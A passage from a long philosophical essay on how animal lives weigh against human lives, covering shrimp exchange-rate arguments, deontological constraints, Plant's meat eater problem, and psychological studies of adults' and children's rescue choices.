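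In Huemer's argument, an 8 per cent risk of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 3.2 years. The first rescue is worth almost five years, so we should carry it out, but the second would then add almost nothing, so we should not go on to do it. The second rescue is therefore permissible only if we haven't already done the first, and we never have two acts that are each permissible whether or not we do the other.

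The argument from the chain of ancestors fails because it assumes that if many creatures outweigh one, we can go on to replace *each* of the many with many more. Suppose that each generation matters 10 per cent less than its children's (unrealistically steep, but it keeps the sums short), and that within a generation each further creature we spare adds half as much as the one before. Two of our parents' generation then outweigh one of us, since 0.9 plus 0.45 is 1.35, and in the same way two creatures from any generation outweigh one from the next. But seven generations back, the first creature spared counts for about 0.48 and any number of them for less than 0.96, so no number outweighs one human. This happens without an infinite jump anywhere in the chain, and transitivity holds throughout.

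A ceiling has the same drawback as Kary's proposal about dogs, since it makes the value of sparing one shrimp depend on what happens to others. Bentham's Bulldog asks why a speck of dust in his eye should be any less bad because people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. If all the shrimp in the world count toward the ceiling, the hundreds of billions that people farm and kill each year may already have brought us close to it, and torturing another would hardly matter. If only the shrimp that a particular rescuer has spared count, someone who has already spared many may walk past a tank of shrimp that a first-time rescuer should stop to save.

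A ceiling of five years doesn't justify refusing every trade, because enough shrimp would still outweigh a 90-year-old woman with two years to live, or a 10 per cent risk of death for someone with 40 years left. For no number of shrimp to outweigh any human life, the ceiling would have to be lower than the value of the shortest life we must save, which might be only days. Torturing any number of shrimp would then be less bad than one person losing a week of life.

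### Infinitesimal shrimp

The same commenter suggests that a shrimp's value might be infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. No finite number of infinitesimals adds up to one, so someone could choose to save one human rather than any number of shrimp and still give each shrimp some value. If all values were ordinary numbers, she would have to value shrimp at zero.

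Bentham's Bulldog replies that this view is coherent but hard to believe. It puts an infinite gap in value somewhere in the chain of ancestors, and it implies that we should torture 10^10,000,000 shrimp to prolong someone's life by a second. Any ordinary chance of helping a human, however slight, would also outweigh any finite number of shrimp. Shrimp would therefore rarely affect our decisions, since they would matter only when the human stakes on both sides were exactly or almost exactly equal. And if beings with far richer lives than ours, like Lohmar's high-welfare species, treated our value as infinitesimal, we would surely object.

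Know Your Meme reports that one X user accepted an implication of this kind. He argued that since a human life plausibly outweighs 10^100 shrimp, a bag of sweets must outweigh 10^10 of them. This reverses Bacus's argument and is just as consistent. But she stipulated that the shrimp are conscious and in agony, so he has to say that their agony matters less than a snack. Deciding that shrimp do not matter would not solve the underlying problem either, because, as Bentham's Bulldog points out, similar arguments apply to people with headaches, and headaches clearly matter at least a little.

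A commenter on the 2026 post argues that small pains never add up to agony, just as a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to a plasma bolt at 10,000°C. But heat does add up, even though temperature doesn't, and a trillion raindrops hold a great deal of it. The commenter is right that no amount of mild discomfort amounts to an experience of agony, but the analogy doesn't show whether enough mild discomfort can be as bad as agony.

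### Infinitely many electrons

Another commenter objects that by the same reasoning we should spare infinitely many electrons from torture instead of saving a human. The probability that electrons can suffer is tiny but not zero, and multiplying it by infinity gives infinite expected suffering.

Bentham's Bulldog fairly asks which of his arguments works for electrons. His chain of ancestors stops at the first conscious organism. It seems obvious that sparing Graham's number of suffering shrimp is better than adding a millisecond to someone's life, but the same claim about electrons isn't obvious, because they almost certainly feel nothing. Bacus stipulates that her shrimp can suffer.

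The objection has more force against other parts of his post. He admits that shrimp may not be conscious but argues that sparing enough of them is still worth it in expectation. He also holds that we have a very strong reason to do something if some plausible ethical theory makes it the best thing anyone ever did by infinite orders of magnitude. But when the stakes are infinite, multiplying them by any probability above zero gives the same infinite result, so a fifty-fifty chance that shrimp suffer counts for no more than a one-in-10^100 chance that electrons do. He could exclude electrons as implausible, but then he would be ignoring small probabilities instead of multiplying by them.

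Ignoring small chances has a drawback too. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kacper Kowalczyk imagines a volcano that threatens two islands, a small one with one person on it and a large one with four. A rescuer can go to the small island, which she is certain to reach, or try for the large one, which she has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each of them has a 20 per cent chance of survival if she heads for the small island, and about 27 per cent if she heads for the large one. Everyone has a better chance if she tries for the large island, and it shouldn't matter who turns out to be where. The same reasoning applies however small the chance of reaching the large island, as long as there are enough people on it.

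This doesn't commit us to rescuing electrons. Kowalczyk's argument covers people for whom death would be equally bad, and if electrons feel nothing, there is nobody on the large island. Kowalczyk also gives a reason to hesitate over very small probabilities. Suppose an expert says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is better than saving one for certain. But a minute error in the estimate could mean the true figure is 0.25 or 2.25. Any estimate of the probability that electrons suffer could be wrong by a vastly larger factor.

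With finite numbers, shrimp and electrons differ a great deal. Even if there is only a 1 per cent chance that shrimp are sentient, sparing 10^100 of them is like sparing 10^98 that are certainly sentient. Very small animals are harder to dismiss than electrons. In *the last stop on the crazy train*, Bentham's Bulldog describes how Vasco Grilo, who had urged people to give to the Shrimp Welfare Project, later counted the welfare of soil nematodes too. These are tiny worms, and there are roughly a billion of them for each human.

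### How little a finite rate settles

If any of the four arguments succeeds, the exchange rate between shrimp and humans is finite, but it doesn't follow that shrimp and humans are equals. Someone who thinks it takes 10^100 tortured shrimp to outweigh one human death firmly rejects Equal Value.

The arguments also don't establish what the rate is. Bacus's calculation gives 10^60 shrimp only because she assumed such a small risk from driving. At one death per 10^8 miles, the same calculation gives 10^18. Both figures are upper limits, since fewer than ten billion shrimp might also justify a mile's drive. Bentham's Bulldog ends his 2025 post with a much bolder claim, that the number is probably below 75 million, which is about how many shrimp he thinks a $5,000 donation can spare from an agonising death. None of his arguments supports that figure. It depends on how much shrimp can suffer, which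 Rethink Priorities tried to estimate, with very uncertain results.

Whether it takes 10^100 shrimp or 75 million to outweigh one human matters in practice. People slaughter about 440 billion farmed shrimp a year, so reaching 10^100 would take more than 10^88 years. A critic could therefore concede everything Bacus argues for and still save the human in every choice anyone will ever face. If the number were 75 million, the critic would have to choose the shrimp quite often.

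A finite rate also concerns which outcome is better, and Kowalczyk warns that conclusions about what we ought to do require further argument. Bacus thinks we should let the stranger die, but says it would still be wrong to kill one person to spare the 10^100 shrimp.

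## Whether one may kill to save the greater number

In *Yes, you should save 10^100 shrimp instead of one human*, Bacus denies that her premises presuppose consequentialism, and she allows that the value of an outcome doesn't always settle whether we may bring it about. Her position is consistent, because only a consequentialist has to say that an outcome's value always settles this.

### The boat, the switch and the footbridge

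Suppose a human and a hundred pigs are in danger, and each pig would lose as much as the dog in the earlier examples. On those invented figures, the pigs would lose 240 in total and the human 40, so under full addition it would be better if the pigs survived. A rescuer could row to the pigs and leave the human in the water. A bystander could divert a trolley away from the pigs and onto the human, or push the human off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

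The same individuals live and die in all three cases, so a consequentialist who would row to the pigs should also be willing to push the human off the footbridge, at least if we set aside effects on everyone else. Most people see large differences between the cases. The rescuer kills nobody. The bystander at the switch kills the human, but she doesn't need his death to save the pigs, who would be just as safe if he jumped clear. On the footbridge she needs his body on the track, so she uses him as a means of saving the pigs.

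A deontological constraint is a rule that forbids an act, such as killing, even when it would lead to the better outcome. Someone who believes in such constraints can accept Action for rescues and reject the stronger version that the cow trolley requires.

### Whom the constraints protect

The table compares four views about when we may kill one individual to save others.

| View | One human to save many pigs | One pig to save five pigs | One pig to save a human |
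|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Yes, if the pigs have more to lose in total | Yes | Yes, if the human has more to lose |
| Constraints for all sentient beings | No | No | No |
| Nozick's formula | No | Yes | Yes, if the human has more to lose |
| Constraints that weaken with moral status | Only for a vast number, if at all | Probably | Usually |

Utilitarians such as Singer hold the first view. The second is close to Regan's, apart from his special principles for prevention cases. It forbids the bystander to kill the human, but it also forbids us to kill one pig to save a child.

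The third view comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Constraints and Animals* (1974), he insists that animals "count for something" and asks whether constraints, which he calls side constraints, protect them too. One answer he considers is "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". According to his fuller wording, given in the encyclopedia article *Robert Nozick*, we should maximise the total happiness of all living beings and place stringent constraints on what anyone may do to humans.

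Nozick didn't endorse the formula, but other philosophers have found it attractive. Kahane and Caviola report in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?* that Thomson thought it permissible to kill one chicken to save five, and that Kagan, who rejects the formula, expects most of us to feel the same about rabbits.

On the fourth view, animals have the same kind of protection as humans, but it is weaker. Suppose we may kill a human only if the others would lose at least 1,000 times as much as he would, and a pig only if they would lose at least twice as much as it would. We may then kill one pig to save five pigs or a human, but not to save one other pig. We may kill the human only to save at least 16,667 pigs, but we may leave him in the water to save as few as 17. So someone who refuses to kill a human to save 10,000 pigs may still have an exchange rate of about 17 pigs to one human.

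Nozick's formula would let a defender of Equal Value say that a cow's life is worth as much as a human's and still forbid the bystander to kill a human for two cows. But nobody does anything to the human in the boat, so only the instruction to maximise applies there. If each mouse's life counts for as much as his, the rescuer must row to the two mice.

She also has to explain why the protection covers only humans. According to Essential Scholars (2022), Nozick thought that the constraints protect our capacity to shape our lives by an overall plan, which allows a life to have meaning. If she gives this reason, she has to explain why a capacity that makes humans inviolable adds nothing to the value of their lives. It also leaves out humans who can't form such a plan. She could say instead that being human is enough, but that gives humans a special standing that is hard to reconcile with her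 claim of equality. Regan derived equal rights from equal inherent value, and a defender who follows him ends up with constraints that protect animals as well.

Nozick's own reason may also apply to animals. In *La ley Conan*, Tavera Villegas starts from Nozick's reflections on animals and argues that they too can have meaningful lives and can therefore have rights.

A utilitarian could adopt something like the formula as a practical rule. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* points out that there are good consequentialist reasons for acting as deontologists do, and that many of these reasons apply only in human society. If surgeons sometimes killed healthy visitors for their organs, people would stay away from hospitals, whereas pigs wouldn't hear about a similar policy for pigs. Such a rule is consistent with equal consideration of interests. But it protects a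 human only because killing him would harm others, so it does little for a hermit whom nobody will miss.

### What people think

The psychologist Lucius Caviola worked with Kahane and other colleagues to test which of these views comes closest to ordinary judgements. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* reports their ten studies with 4,662 participants, most of them Americans who took part online for a small payment.

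Most of the studies put the same species on both sides of the choice, so the number of animals a human is worth doesn't matter. If people object more to killing ten humans to save a hundred humans than to killing ten pigs to save a hundred pigs, the reason can't be that they think one human is worth many pigs.

In the main scenario, a rare virus will kill a hundred individuals. The only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy ones, who would otherwise live but will die as a result. In the first study, 905 participants each judged this choice for one species, on a scale from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). They also said how many individuals would have to be saved to justify killing the ten, or that no number would be enough. The table gives the results for humans and four of the five animals.

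| Species | Average rating | No number is enough | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

The gap between humans and animals was much wider than the gaps among the animals. Only pandas and dogs differed reliably from pigs. But Nozick's formula predicts that nobody would object to killing ten pigs to save a hundred, and a quarter of the participants who judged pigs said that no number saved would justify it.

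Another study used the switch and footbridge cases, with one victim and five others to save. Diverting the trolley got an average rating of 5.03 when all six were zebras and 4.19 when they were human. Pushing got 3.95 for zebras and 2.86 for humans. So the way of killing mattered about as much as the victim's species, and pushing a zebra was rated slightly worse than diverting a trolley onto a human.

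A low rating could mean that someone strongly objects to killing or that she cares little about saving more lives. To separate the two, the researchers gave 113 people some dilemmas in which killing would save more lives and others in which it would save fewer. The method assumes that a participant judges by consequences with probability *U*, and that when she doesn't, she condemns the killing with probability *D* simply because it is killing. If killing has the worse consequences, she condemns it with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. If it has the better ones, she condemns it with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by 1 − *U* gives *D*.

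The researchers did this for each person, but the group averages give a good idea of the result. *D* is about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, which is a large difference. *U* is about 0.25 for humans and 0.33 for pigs, which is not a statistically significant difference. People were more willing to kill pigs mainly because they minded killing them less.

One study did mix species. It asked 142 people whether it would be right to kill ten individuals to save a hundred.

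| Kill ten | Save a hundred | Right | Never right, whatever the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Humans | Humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Pigs | Pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

The brief wording may have left some participants unsure whether the ten would have died anyway, which could help explain why half accepted killing humans. The top row is the closest the studies come to the critics' cases, but it is about killing, so it doesn't show that five in six people would let a human drown to save any number of pigs.

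In a further study, participants tended to agree that one chair is less valuable than two (5.36 on a scale of agreement from 1 to 7), agreed slightly about pigs (4.48) and disagreed about humans (2.35). If we take the last answer literally, most of them reject Addition for human lives, but some may just have disliked the sound of calling a human "less valuable".

### Suffering, intelligence and species

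Participants might protect humans more because they think humans suffer more or are more intelligent. Caviola and colleagues tested both explanations. In one study, 233 people judged the vaccine case either for chimpanzees or for humans with cognitive impairments so severe that they were less intelligent than the chimpanzees. Participants still rated killing the chimpanzees as more acceptable (4.43, compared with 3.47 for the humans).

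In another study, 201 people judged either puppies with an extremely high capacity for happiness and pain, or patients in a persistent vegetative state who would never feel anything again. They rated killing the puppies 3.80 and killing the patients 3.10, even though they said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies. So neither suffering nor intelligence can explain the whole difference.

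Intelligence explains part of it. When 625 people judged the vaccine case for an imaginary alien species, they gave more protection to aliens with language and long-term plans than to those that acted on instinct. Whether the aliens could suffer made no difference. Feeling close to the victims also made no difference, since participants judged their own dogs much as they judged dogs they would never meet.

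The difference also appeared in behaviour. The researchers told 200 people on the Oxford campus about a planned experiment that would cause pain to either 50 young pigs or 50 human infants to help thousands of others of the same kind. The experiment was fictional. Of those told about infants, 38 per cent wrote arguments for a campaign against it, compared with 19 per cent of those told about pigs. Out of a £3 payment, the first group donated an average of 52p to the campaign and the second group 21p.

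The researchers conclude that people apply constraints against harming animals as well as humans, and that these constraints weaken as the victim's moral status falls. They call this "multilevel weighted deontology". This account fits the averages better than Nozick's formula does, and better than the view that killing one pig to save five pigs is just as wrong as killing one human to save five humans.

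However, if some people never allow the killing and others always do, the mean falls in the middle even when nobody has a weak constraint. A rating below 7 may also express regret. In a version about destroying ten chairs or paintings to save a hundred, 155 of 177 participants gave an average rating below 7. The researchers suggest that some people may have very weak constraints even about objects, but it seems at least as likely that few people use the end of a scale. The better evidence for constraints on killing animals is that objects scored 5.83, against 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and that some participants said no number of animals would be enough.

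Kahane and Caviola argue that most people are "deontological all the way down", so Nozick's formula loses the support it seemed to get from common sense. This doesn't refute the formula, since a Kantian could still argue that constraints come from autonomy, which pigs lack. Kahane and Caviola reply with Kagan's point that such capacities come in degrees, which suggests that pigs have weaker protection rather than none. They add that the Kantian argument relies on our intuitions about killing people. If we have similar but weaker intuitions about killing pigs, our intuitions probably don't respond to something that only people have.

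Kahane and Caviola are also cautious about the graded view. The case of the vegetative patients suggests that people protect humans partly just for being human, which Kahane and Caviola doubt is morally relevant. They think it would be premature to reject every intuition that favours humans, because many things shape these intuitions and some may be relevant. But they conclude that the moral gap between humans and animals is probably a good deal smaller than most people believe. A humanist like Setiya would resist this conclusion, because if being human matters in itself, participants who protected the patients were responding to something morally relevant.

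### Saving a stranger who eats meat

Constraints on killing are no help with a problem that Plant (2022), in *The Meat Eater Problem*, raises for people who object to factory farming, because nobody in it has to kill anyone. In a famous example of Singer's, you walk past a shallow pond and see a drowning child, whom you can save at the cost of your expensive suit. Nearly everyone thinks you must. Singer and many others also think it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat because of the suffering it causes. Plant argues that the two beliefs may be incompatible:

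1. We aren't required to save someone if saving him would be the greater evil.
2. Meat eaters cause so much animal suffering that saving an average stranger would be the greater evil.
3. So we aren't required to save strangers, even when it is easy.

To support the first premise, Plant imagines that the person in the pond is a dictator who will go on to torture and terrorise thousands. Hardly anyone thinks you must pull him out.

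Plant bases the second premise on a calculation. Americans keep about five chickens alive at any time per person, so a year of an American diet involves roughly five years of chicken life. Plant leaves out other animals for simplicity. He thinks an average hour of human life is only mildly pleasant, while many chickens bred for meat spend their last weeks in chronic pain. If the average chicken is as unhappy as the average human is happy, a meat eater causes five times as much unhappiness as he enjoys happiness. Saving him does more good than harm only if he is more than five times as happy as each chicken is unhappy.

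Rethink Priorities' 2023 estimates don't settle whether the five chicken-years outweigh the human year. Suppose the good and bad halves of each welfare range are equal in size, and the average chicken is as close to its worst possible welfare as the average human is to their best. At the median estimate of a chicken's welfare range, 0.332 of a human's, the five chicken-years outweigh the human year by 1.66 to 1, but at the 5th percentile they have only a hundredth of its weight.

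Plant claims only that someone who objects to factory farming can't dismiss the second premise, not that it is true. If she says we can't compare human happiness with chicken misery, he answers that she already did so when she decided that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering. But that comparison is much easier. We can be confident that seven weeks of misery outweigh a few dinners without having any idea how many such weeks outweigh forty years of someone's life.

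Other replies give humans more weight. Friendship and knowledge may make our lives better apart from the happiness they bring, but on the one-to-one assumption they would have to contribute four times as much as happiness does. If we appeal to moral status, we have to discount the chickens' suffering by at least 80 per cent, which is more than Plant thinks any living philosopher would defend. Limited aggregation may not help either, since a chicken that lives for seven weeks is awake for more than 750 hours, and its suffering is more serious than a headache.

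Meat grown from cells might one day replace factory farming, but it would have to do so very soon. If the person in the pond is 30 and has 40 years to live, then on the same assumption his diet will cause as much unhappiness in the next eight years as he will have happiness in all 40.

The most natural reply is that you should save him and then do something for the chickens. You could ask him to stop eating meat, though Plant expects he would think you were mad. You could also donate to an animal charity. Plant objects that a consequentialist should make the donation and leave him in the pond, because that has the best result. He adds that non-consequentialists generally don't let us make up for harming some individuals by helping others. For instance, nobody may torture a few people and then pay Amnesty International to prevent more torture elsewhere. This is a weak answer to non-consequentialists,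 because the rescuer doesn't torture anyone and only saves a man who later decides what to eat.

That difference may matter even without a donation. Plant considers Kamm's suggestion that we give less weight to effects that depend on what the person we save does next, but he assumes a discount of about 10 per cent, which wouldn't be enough. Someone might think the discount should be much steeper when the person saved is free to change his habits, though the dictator case shows that it can't be total.

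Plant also leaves out the effects of an extra human life on wild animals and on the rest of society, which he admits may be a serious omission. Those effects could be large, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad. The argument is also much weaker in poor countries, where people eat less meat.

If the second premise is true, consequentialists have to conclude that we have a duty to leave the stranger in the pond. Plant denies that we may therefore kill people who eat meat. Non-consequentialists can say that killing needs a much stronger justification than letting someone die. That answer depends on how strict the constraint against killing is, since people who would divert a trolley onto one person to save five already accept a ratio of five to one. Non-consequentialists can also fairly say that nobody should kill based on a guess about how chickens feel. Consequentialists have no such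 constraint, so Plant tells them that killing people is exceedingly unlikely to do the most good, partly because a killer who is imprisoned can do little to help chickens.

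## Whether our judgements about these cases are reliable

Plant's argument will persuade few people to leave a stranger in the pond. Most will decide he has made a mistake somewhere, just as critics of animal ethics decide that Equal Value must be false because we have to save the human. Both groups trust a judgement about a case more than an argument, and Aaltola thinks many critics of animal ethics haven't earned the right to do so.

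Aaltola argues that some critics reason in a circle, because they begin with the belief that humans have greater value, find equality absurd for that reason, and then cite the absurdity as proof of the belief. Her example is Eric Moore, who calls equality between species "unacceptable" without clearly explaining why. She grants that the argument needn't be circular. A critic could complain that equality makes decisions impossibly difficult, for instance, without assuming anything about what humans are worth.

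Verdict needn't be circular either. It is a judgement about one rescue, and we can check whether it depends on the general claim that humans have greater value by looking at people who reject that claim. Regan thinks the dog and the human have equal inherent value, but he would still throw the dog overboard. Singer has long argued against preferring our own species, but he too thinks that a normal human usually has more to lose. A sceptic could reply that both men absorbed the usual ranking as children and later built theories to fit it, but that would be a claim about where their judgement came from, which evidence could support or undermine.

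The charge is fairer when made against ridicule. Aaltola mentions one theory that we laugh because we feel superior and another that we laugh because something is out of place. A cow with legal rights is funny on both theories, but only to someone who already thinks that cows belong in a lower category. The laughter reflects that ranking but doesn't support it, and it isn't a considered judgement in Regan's sense.

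Michael believes Verdict meets this standard. He anticipates the objection that lifeboat cases almost never happen, and that arguing about them cuts ethics off from the decisions people face. He answers that a case can test a theory whether or not it is real, provided people agree about it on reflection. Such cases are "touchstones for the coherence of our ethical theories". He doesn't claim the judgement is infallible. When it conflicts with a theory, we have to change the theory or reconsider the judgement.

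Michael is right that an unlikely case can be useful. A choice between one human and one dog, with nothing else at stake, removes many of the complications of real decisions. His appeal to agreement is weaker, because everyone he counts is human. An all-male jury might once have agreed almost unanimously that men were wiser than women. Most of us would also save a chimpanzee rather than an earthworm, where we have nothing to gain, and this gives his appeal some support. But it doesn't show that we judge fairly when one of the victims is human.

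### The meaning of "human"

Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein think we shouldn't ask for independent support at all. Aaltola reports that Raimond Gaita calls the more radical claims of equality between humans and animals a form of "meaning-blindness", because they make no sense in the language we speak. He draws on Cora Diamond, who is a vegetarian on moral grounds but thinks Singer and Regan rely too heavily on theory. For Diamond, the idea that humans have special value is already part of what "human" means to us. On her view, our special treatment of humans doesn't depend on finding a property that justifies it, and if we look for a further reason, we may lose our understanding of what "human" means.

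Someone who asks what property of his friends justifies visiting them in hospital has probably misunderstood friendship. On Diamond's view, someone who asks why we should row to the human may be making a similar mistake.

Aaltola agrees that we can't judge from outside all our concepts, but she replies that describing how we think doesn't justify it. A sexist society may build sexism into its idea of a woman, but that doesn't lead us to accept the sexism. She adds that our language contains competing ideas about animals, so we have some choice about which to emphasise. She prefers another part of Diamond's work, where Diamond urges us to attend to the animal in front of us instead of retreating into theory. Aaltola suggests that people who do this may find equality less ridiculous.

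The comparison with sexism is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the meaning of a word settles the argument. Diamond's defenders could say that people criticised sexism from within their language, by insisting that women are human beings too. But her critics can do the same for animals, perhaps by pointing out that many of us already call a dog one of the family. And even if "human" implies special value, we still wouldn't know whether that value outweighs two dogs or two million.

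If the priority of humans were part of the word's meaning, we might also expect everyone who has learned the word to share that priority. Five-year-olds know what a person is, and psychologists have asked them whom they would save.

### Two sinking boats

Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, compared children with adults by asking them about two sinking boats whose passengers couldn't swim. Participants could save one boat or say that they couldn't decide. In some questions, one boat held a single person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. In others, one boat held a single animal and the other held several people. The researchers recruited 622 participants for two studies and analysed the answers of 554. Some of those excluded had failed a basic check by saving both plates and worms rather than a person.

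The first study included 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults. The table gives their answers when each boat had one passenger.

| Choice | Group | Save the human | Save the animal | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| One human or one dog | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| One human or one pig | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

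When the other boat held a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 per cent of the adults still saved the human. Most children also saved ten pigs rather than one person. According to the paper's abstract, "almost all" adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. This exaggerates the result for dogs, since nearly four in ten adults either saved the dogs or couldn't decide.

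Wilks et al. also combined each participant's answers into a score from −14.96 (always favouring the animals) to 14.96 (always favouring the humans). When the animals were dogs, adults averaged 9.89 and children averaged 0.24, a score statistically indistinguishable from treating dogs and humans as equals. But few of these children firmly held that dogs and humans are equal. Those who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26 and the rest averaged 2.40, so their opposite leanings nearly cancelled out.

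The children might have been reporting which boat they wanted to save, rather than which they thought it was right to save. So in the second study, 61 children and 64 adults predicted what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The gap between children and adults was about as wide as before. Even this question doesn't quite test Verdict, because Mr. X could save the human while believing that it would have been permissible to save the dog. So the 85 per cent figure is evidence that adults prefer to save the human, but we don't know how many of those adults would condemn someone who saved the dog.

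The preference for saving humans over animals seems widespread. Wilks et al. cite a large study of dilemmas about self-driving cars, in which it was one of the two strongest preferences worldwide, along with saving the greater number. People do make exceptions, as Michael expected. The researchers suspect that many adults would save a puppy rather than ten serial killers, and that plenty of children would save their mother rather than any number of animals.

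The children and adults gave similar ratings for how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel. Wilks et al. infer that something other than beliefs about intelligence and sentience must explain why their judgements differ. This is reasonable, but they didn't ask how long dogs live or what death takes away. A six-year-old may not realise that the dog will be dead in ten years anyway, or how much the person in the other boat still has ahead of her. If so, some of the difference is due to what adults know, and on the views of Singer, Regan and Michael, that knowledge should settle the matter.

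### Clever monkeys

Adults might save the human because he is human or because he can think and plan in ways that a dog can't. To separate these explanations, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, told participants about a magical snowfall that made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, a change their descendants inherited. The clever people and monkeys were equally clever, and could speak, solve difficult puzzles and plan for the future. The less clever people and monkeys were also equal to each other in intelligence, and could do none of these things. All of them were equally able to feel pain and emotion.

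The researchers used the sinking boats again with 122 participants in the United States and 185 in Spain. The children were between six and ten years old. In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person and 1 that everyone saved the monkey.

| Person | Monkey | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever | Less clever | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
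| Clever | Clever | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever | Less clever | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| Less clever | Clever | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever | Cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Singer's explanation of Verdict doesn't easily account for the third row. Neither the person nor the monkey can plan for the future, so no plans are at stake, yet adults in both countries strongly favoured the person. They seem to give some weight to being human as such, as we should according to Kieran Setiya's humanism. But they also give weight to capacities, since their preference for the person almost disappeared when the monkey was clever and the person wasn't.

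This doesn't completely rule out the size of the loss as an explanation. Caviola and colleagues made the victims equal in intelligence and feeling but didn't say how long each would live, and they list lifespan among the factors they didn't control. Someone who assumed that the person had 50 years left and the monkey 15 could have saved the person for the reason Michael gives.

In every row, the children leaned less towards the person than adults from their own country did, although the difference in the fourth row was not statistically significant in the United States. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children give less weight to species alone than adults do.

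The Spanish participants also chose between one person and five monkeys. When the person was clever and the monkeys were less clever, which is the case closest to real life, the adults averaged −0.15. Given how widely the answers varied, about half of them must have saved the person and more than a third the monkeys. When all six were clever, more adults saved the monkeys than the person. The researchers recruited these adults informally, many of them in parks, and a story about talking monkeys may have made monkeys in general seem more important. Even so, the adults were divided when there were five monkeys, though they had clearly favoured the person over one monkey.

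Researchers have also given the boat test to language models. In *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), seven models from 2024 and 2025 nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 dogs or pigs. In a separate test, however, they showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity. Their training data probably included these tests, and they learned from human writing in any case, so their answers aren't independent support for Verdict.

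### A learned judgement

Wilks et al. suggest that the strong priority adults give to humans may be a "socially acquired ideology". They found no clear change between the ages of five and nine, so they suspect that this priority develops in adolescence, as young people learn how we use animals for food and in laboratories. This is still a guess, because neither project tested teenagers or followed the same children as they grew up, and the children came from Western countries. Among adults, older Americans favoured humans over dogs more than younger ones did, which could be because people change as they get older or because attitudes differ between generations.

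Even if the guess is correct and we learn to put humans first, we are not necessarily wrong to do so. Most of us also learned from other people that slavery is wrong and that seven eights are 56. The important question is whether we would have come to believe the same thing even if it were false. A child can check her times tables by counting, but it is much harder to say how we could check that a human matters more than a dog.

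There is some reason to distrust these judgements. If we come to rank animals lower because we learn that we eat them, the ranking may be an excuse for eating them. But this can't be the whole explanation. Very few Americans eat dogs, yet 85 per cent of the adults saved the human rather than the dog. Philosophers who condemn the meat industry also save the human, though they don't need an excuse for eating animals.

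The same suspicion applies to the children. Caviola and colleagues point out that children grow up with pets and with characters like Peppa Pig and Clifford the Big Red Dog, and few young children know much about slaughterhouses. A child who saves the pig may see more clearly what pigs deserve, or she may be thinking of a character like Peppa. Children's judgements about people aren't obviously a better guide either. When the Spanish participants could save one clever person or five less clever people, the adults strongly favoured the five, but the children showed no reliable preference. Hardly anyone would take this as evidence that five people matter no more than one.

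So the experiments with children don't refute Verdict, and they give Aaltola only part of what she needs. They make it likely that the judgement isn't simply built into us or into the word "person", so a critic of animal ethics can't treat it as something any competent speaker must accept. He can still say that adults have thought longer and know more about what a human life contains, but that is a reason for Verdict, and we can assess it.

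### Real mice

Even a sincere answer to an imaginary case may not match what someone would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn et al. (2018) led students at Ghent University one at a time into a room with five mice in one cage and one mouse in another, both cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked.

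Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation, and 66 per cent of them said they would press it. Those who read about the mice were about twice as likely to leave the shock where it was (34 per cent, against 16). The students in the room had also answered ten hypothetical trolley dilemmas beforehand. Their answers didn't predict whether they pressed the button, though those who had favoured saving the greater number felt less doubt and discomfort about their choice.

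On average, the students were 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, but only 12 were certain of it, and most felt very uncomfortable. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that other researchers had already compared real and imaginary trolley problems. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) describe the group who only read about the mice as a second, smaller sample, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

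Since every victim was a mouse, the experiment can't show whether people would really row to a human rather than a dog. It is more relevant to the switch cases, where it suggests that people may be more willing to harm one to spare five than they say they are. That should make us more cautious about drawing firm principles from the earlier studies of sacrifice, which also relied mostly on imaginary cases.

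It is less of a threat to Michael's method. He uses imaginary cases to find out what we think is right, and people under pressure often do things they think are wrong. A student with 20 seconds to decide, who half suspects a trick, isn't obviously in a better position to judge than one reading quietly at a desk. In any case, most students in both groups chose to spare the five, although the size of the majority differed.

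### Two thousand birds

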